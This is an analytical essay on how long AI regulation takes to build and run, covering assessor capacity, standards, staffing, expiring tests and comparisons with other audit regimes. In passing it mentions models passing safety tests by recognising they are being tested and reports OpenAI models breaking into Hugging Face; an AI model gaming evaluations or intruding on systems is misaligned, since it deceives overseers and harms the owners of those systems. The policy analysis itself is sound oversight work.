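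Nine cases can't prove a general rule, and the dates are not strictly comparable. The six years for defence suppliers are counted from an announcement, while the 18 months in Illinois are a planned timeline that nobody has yet had to meet.

### How long it takes to check everyone

A regulator has to finish setting up and then work through the firms:

Time to check everyone once = set-up time + (firms × assessor-weeks per firm) ÷ (assessors × working weeks a year)

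Suppose set-up takes three years, each firm needs 100 assessor-weeks, and 20 assessors each work 45 weeks a year, for a total of 900 assessor-weeks a year. These numbers are invented, but 100 is close to the 84 assessor-weeks that METR's published work suggested for one developer.

| Firms | Set-up | Queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 years | 0.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 27 | 3 years | 3 years | 6 years |
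| 600 | 3 years | 66.7 years | 69.7 years |

With six firms, set-up takes more than four fifths of the total time. Doubling the government's assessors to 40 would save four months, less than the government would save by finishing set-up a year early. With 600 firms, doubling the assessors would save 33 years, and taking a year off set-up would hardly matter.

The work per firm matters as much as the number of firms. The EU's notified bodies for medical devices have about 15 assessor-weeks a year for each client, based on their staff and client numbers. At that rate, the 20 assessors would need 10 years to get through 600 firms, instead of 67 years.

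Frontier developers also release new models, and each release may need its own check. Suppose each of the six firms releases four models a year and each release takes 30 assessor-weeks to check. If release checks come first, they use 720 of the 900 assessor-weeks available each year, leaving 180 for the full check of each firm. The first round of full checks then takes 3.3 years instead of eight months. With five releases per firm a year, the release checks would use all 900 assessor-weeks and the first round would never finish. Hiring matters much more when releases also need checks, even with so few firms. At four releases per firm, ten extra assessors would cut the first round to just under a year.

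### What has to wait for what

Some steps in setting up a regime have to wait for others. An authority can't approve assessors until it exists and has a standard for judging their competence. But officials can write the appeals procedure and hire staff while experts are still drafting the standard.

Suppose a country needs 12 months to create an authority, 24 to write a standard with a test method, 12 to accredit assessors and 9 to set up an appeals tribunal. These jobs take 57 months if done one after another. If everything except accreditation starts at once, accreditation can begin after 24 months and the first assessment after 36. The authority could be a year late without delaying the first assessment, but every month lost on the standard would delay that assessment by a month.

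The EU was late with both the standards and the authorities for high-risk AI. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Many had either not announced their choice or not yet put it into law.

Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission is to request further standards for manufacturers that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. Drafters should base these on standards already listed in the Official Journal, so they can't finish until the main AI standards are ready.

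As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard for high-risk AI systems appeared a little over three years after the Commission requested it. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a first standard for general-purpose models in spring 2030. Developers can follow the Code of Practice in the meantime, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

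### Testing four explanations of delay

**Missing standards** explain the delay to the EU's high-risk rules better than they explain delays elsewhere. Legislators blamed that delay on standards, guidance and national authorities not being ready in time. But the defence scheme had a standard from the start, so having a standard is not enough to make a regime quick. Standards also don't always take years to write. China finalised its test of chatbot answers within months. A standard takes longer when experts have to agree on something that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether a model might escape human control.

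**A shortage of people** held up the defence scheme and slowed the American accounting board. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found staff and budget shortages had hampered enforcement of the EU's AI Act. A shortage of assessors can lengthen set-up as well as the queue, because the specialists who could assess a frontier model are often the same people who could write the standard for assessing it. It can therefore cause delays even when a rule covers only six firms, although the formula suggests it should matter little in that case.

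The US testing centre can't stop a release, however many models it tests, because it lacks the **legal authority**. Legislators can propose new powers quickly. Within days of OpenAI disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to The Next Web. The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train.

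Legal powers may still be hard to use. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could now evaluate models before release. But lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers a company's internal tests. An order to withdraw a publicly downloadable model also cannot remove the copies people already have.

**Political choice** shows in what governments decided not to do. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration nevertheless rejected calls for a slowdown. Trump told reporters that the country could have guardrails but that "whoever wins AI, wins". The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness slowed the EU's AI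 Act, and that the European Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more firmly if other countries would not follow. Raposo saw the same concern in the language around the July amendment, which stressed simplification and lighter burdens.

Politicians also influence the other three causes, since they decide when powers begin and how many people an office can hire. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the amendment that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but they made this subject to the EU's budget process, so the office may not get them.

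Political will cannot speed up every step, though. In 2023 EU legislators took ten weeks to extend the deadline for medical device certificates, but they could not have produced the thousands of missing certificates in that time. More money would let an AI office hire testers sooner, but the testers would still have to work out how to measure loss of control.

Missing standards and authorities best explain the delay to Europe's rules for high-risk AI, although concerns about competitiveness made the delay more welcome. In Washington, the main obstacle is political, because the government already has a testing centre and bills in Congress would give it powers. Illinois has both problems, because nobody has written detailed audit criteria and legislators assigned nobody to write them.

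### The case for waiting

Delay can also be deliberate and sensible. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier law, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California responded by letting developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write stricter rules.

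Older regimes give some reason to worry about acting early. The Defense Department redesigned its certification scheme two years after announcing it, and the EU is simplifying its medical device law before the law fully applies. A government that set a numerical limit on dangerous abilities in 2024 might have chosen a test that today's models can pass by recognising that they are being tested.

But waiting produces evidence only if somebody collects it. GovAI says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

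The dilemma applies more to setting a threshold than to training assessors, agreeing on confidentiality rules and securing access to models. Setting a threshold too early could lead a regulator to block harmless models or approve dangerous ones. Starting the other work early carries much less risk, because a regulator will need it whatever threshold it eventually chooses. A government can start that work at once and set the threshold later.

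### Tests that expire before they are ready

A test of an AI model stops being useful once models all score near the maximum or recognise it, whereas the maximum safe level of particles in factory smoke does not change when factories get better at making cloth.

Suppose drafters design a test around the models available when they begin, and it gives useful results for 24 months from that point. If writing and approving it takes 18 months, regulators can use it for only six. Starting a new version every six months would give them a continuous supply of working tests, but would require three drafting teams at once.

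If progress in AI doubles in speed, the same test might last only 12 months. It would then expire six months before publication, and so would every later version unless drafting became faster or the tests lasted longer. More drafting teams would not help, since each would still finish too late, and more assessors would only run more expired tests. These figures are invented, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that a doubling is realistic.

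One remedy is to put the parts that change slowly in law and let a technical body replace the rest. China's standard fixes the pass rates but requires developers to update their questions at least monthly. Monthly updates work for questions about forbidden content, which are easy to write. They are harder for tests of whether a model can break into a company's network, because specialists may need months to build a realistic test.

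Checks of a company's procedures and records go out of date more slowly than tests of what its models can do, so a regime could keep up with the company's conduct while falling behind on its models' capabilities.

### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine regimes in other industries for guidance on who should audit advanced AI. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was European and covered large online platforms.

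Researchers found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. Public bodies also did more where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public officials help write the tests, gather evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors do most of the auditing and officials check the auditors.

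For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings or could reveal how to misuse it. They would let private auditors, under public supervision, review a company's governance and security and run simple benchmarks.

The study also counted the public staff doing this work in seven of the American regimes. It then scaled those counts to an industry with $25 billion in yearly revenue, its estimate for US generative AI at the time.

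| Regime | Public staff | Scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude from this that the United States and the EU might each need hundreds of public staff to audit AI if the risks stay high and uncertain and a few developers still dominate. The safety team at the EU's AI Office has about 40 people.

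The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it are weak, as Stein and colleagues largely acknowledge. The nuclear figure scales up a few dozen people from a market they put at only about $0.36 billion, so a small error in the market's size would change the result by hundreds of people. The figure for company accounts includes the officials who oversee the accounting board but not the board's own inspectors. Scaling by revenue implies that an office must double its staff whenever AI revenue doubles, even if it still has the same six developers to check. The study also does not measure whether any of the nine regimes works well.

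Stein and colleagues also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work it would take to assess one model. If AI's risks proved high, the specialists expected each of four kinds of test to need 10 to 100 people for a month: attempts by experts to misuse the model, tests of its abilities with extra tools, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. The four tests together would take 160 to 1,600 assessor-weeks, counting a month as four weeks.

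If six developers had one such model each, the 20 assessors in the earlier example would need between one and almost eleven years to test them all. At the upper end, testing would take longer than setting up the regime. The estimate of 84 assessor-weeks based on METR's work is much lower, partly because METR reviewed evidence that Anthropic already had and did not run large trials with users. When there are few firms, set-up takes most of the time only if the regulator keeps the assessment fairly narrow.

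### Four shortcuts

**Starting with the largest firms** lets a regulator cover most of the market sooner. The accounting board did this by inspecting the four biggest audit firms first. In the 600-firm example, a regulator that began with the 10 largest could finish with them about 13 months after set-up. It would still have to write the standard and find assessors before starting, so this approach saves little time under a frontier law that covers only six firms. It also works badly if a small company builds a dangerous model, unless the regulator can add firms based on what their models can do.

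**Borrowing standards** can shorten set-up by years. The European Parliament and Council will let machinery manufacturers use the AI Act's standards until the machinery law has its own. They also told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can drop duplicated requirements. Frontier AI regulators could also borrow standards for cybersecurity, record-keeping and auditors' independence. But no other industry has a test for loss of control, and a borrowed measure may miss what matters, as New York's hiring formula can.

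**Provisional accreditation** lets assessors start before anyone has fully checked them. In the invented schedule, it could move the first assessment from month 36 to month 24. The Defense Department's 27-month provisional period makes sense when certifying every supplier will take many years. But with only six developers, the 20 assessors would finish the first round in eight months, so every developer could hold a certificate from assessors nobody had fully checked. A regulator of frontier AI would need a much shorter provisional period and should have a second team repeat part of each assessment.

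**Direct government inspection** avoids the need to accredit private auditors first. It also helps develop the missing standards, because inspectors learn what a good test looks like by running tests. Stein and colleagues report that public bodies in aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity used their continuing access to companies to write more standardised guidelines, and that private auditors could later take over some of the work. They suggest that governments keep a pool of approved outside experts to call on when many new models appear at once.

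The drawbacks of using a government office are that it must compete with developers for staff and needs a legal right of access to their models, which the US centre lacks. The AI Office has had this right since August 2026, although the Commission has not yet delivered its promised plan for how access to frontier models should work. Of the regimes that now cover frontier developers, the EU's could start compulsory testing soonest, because the AI Office does not have to wait for a new law, a harmonised standard or an accredited auditor.
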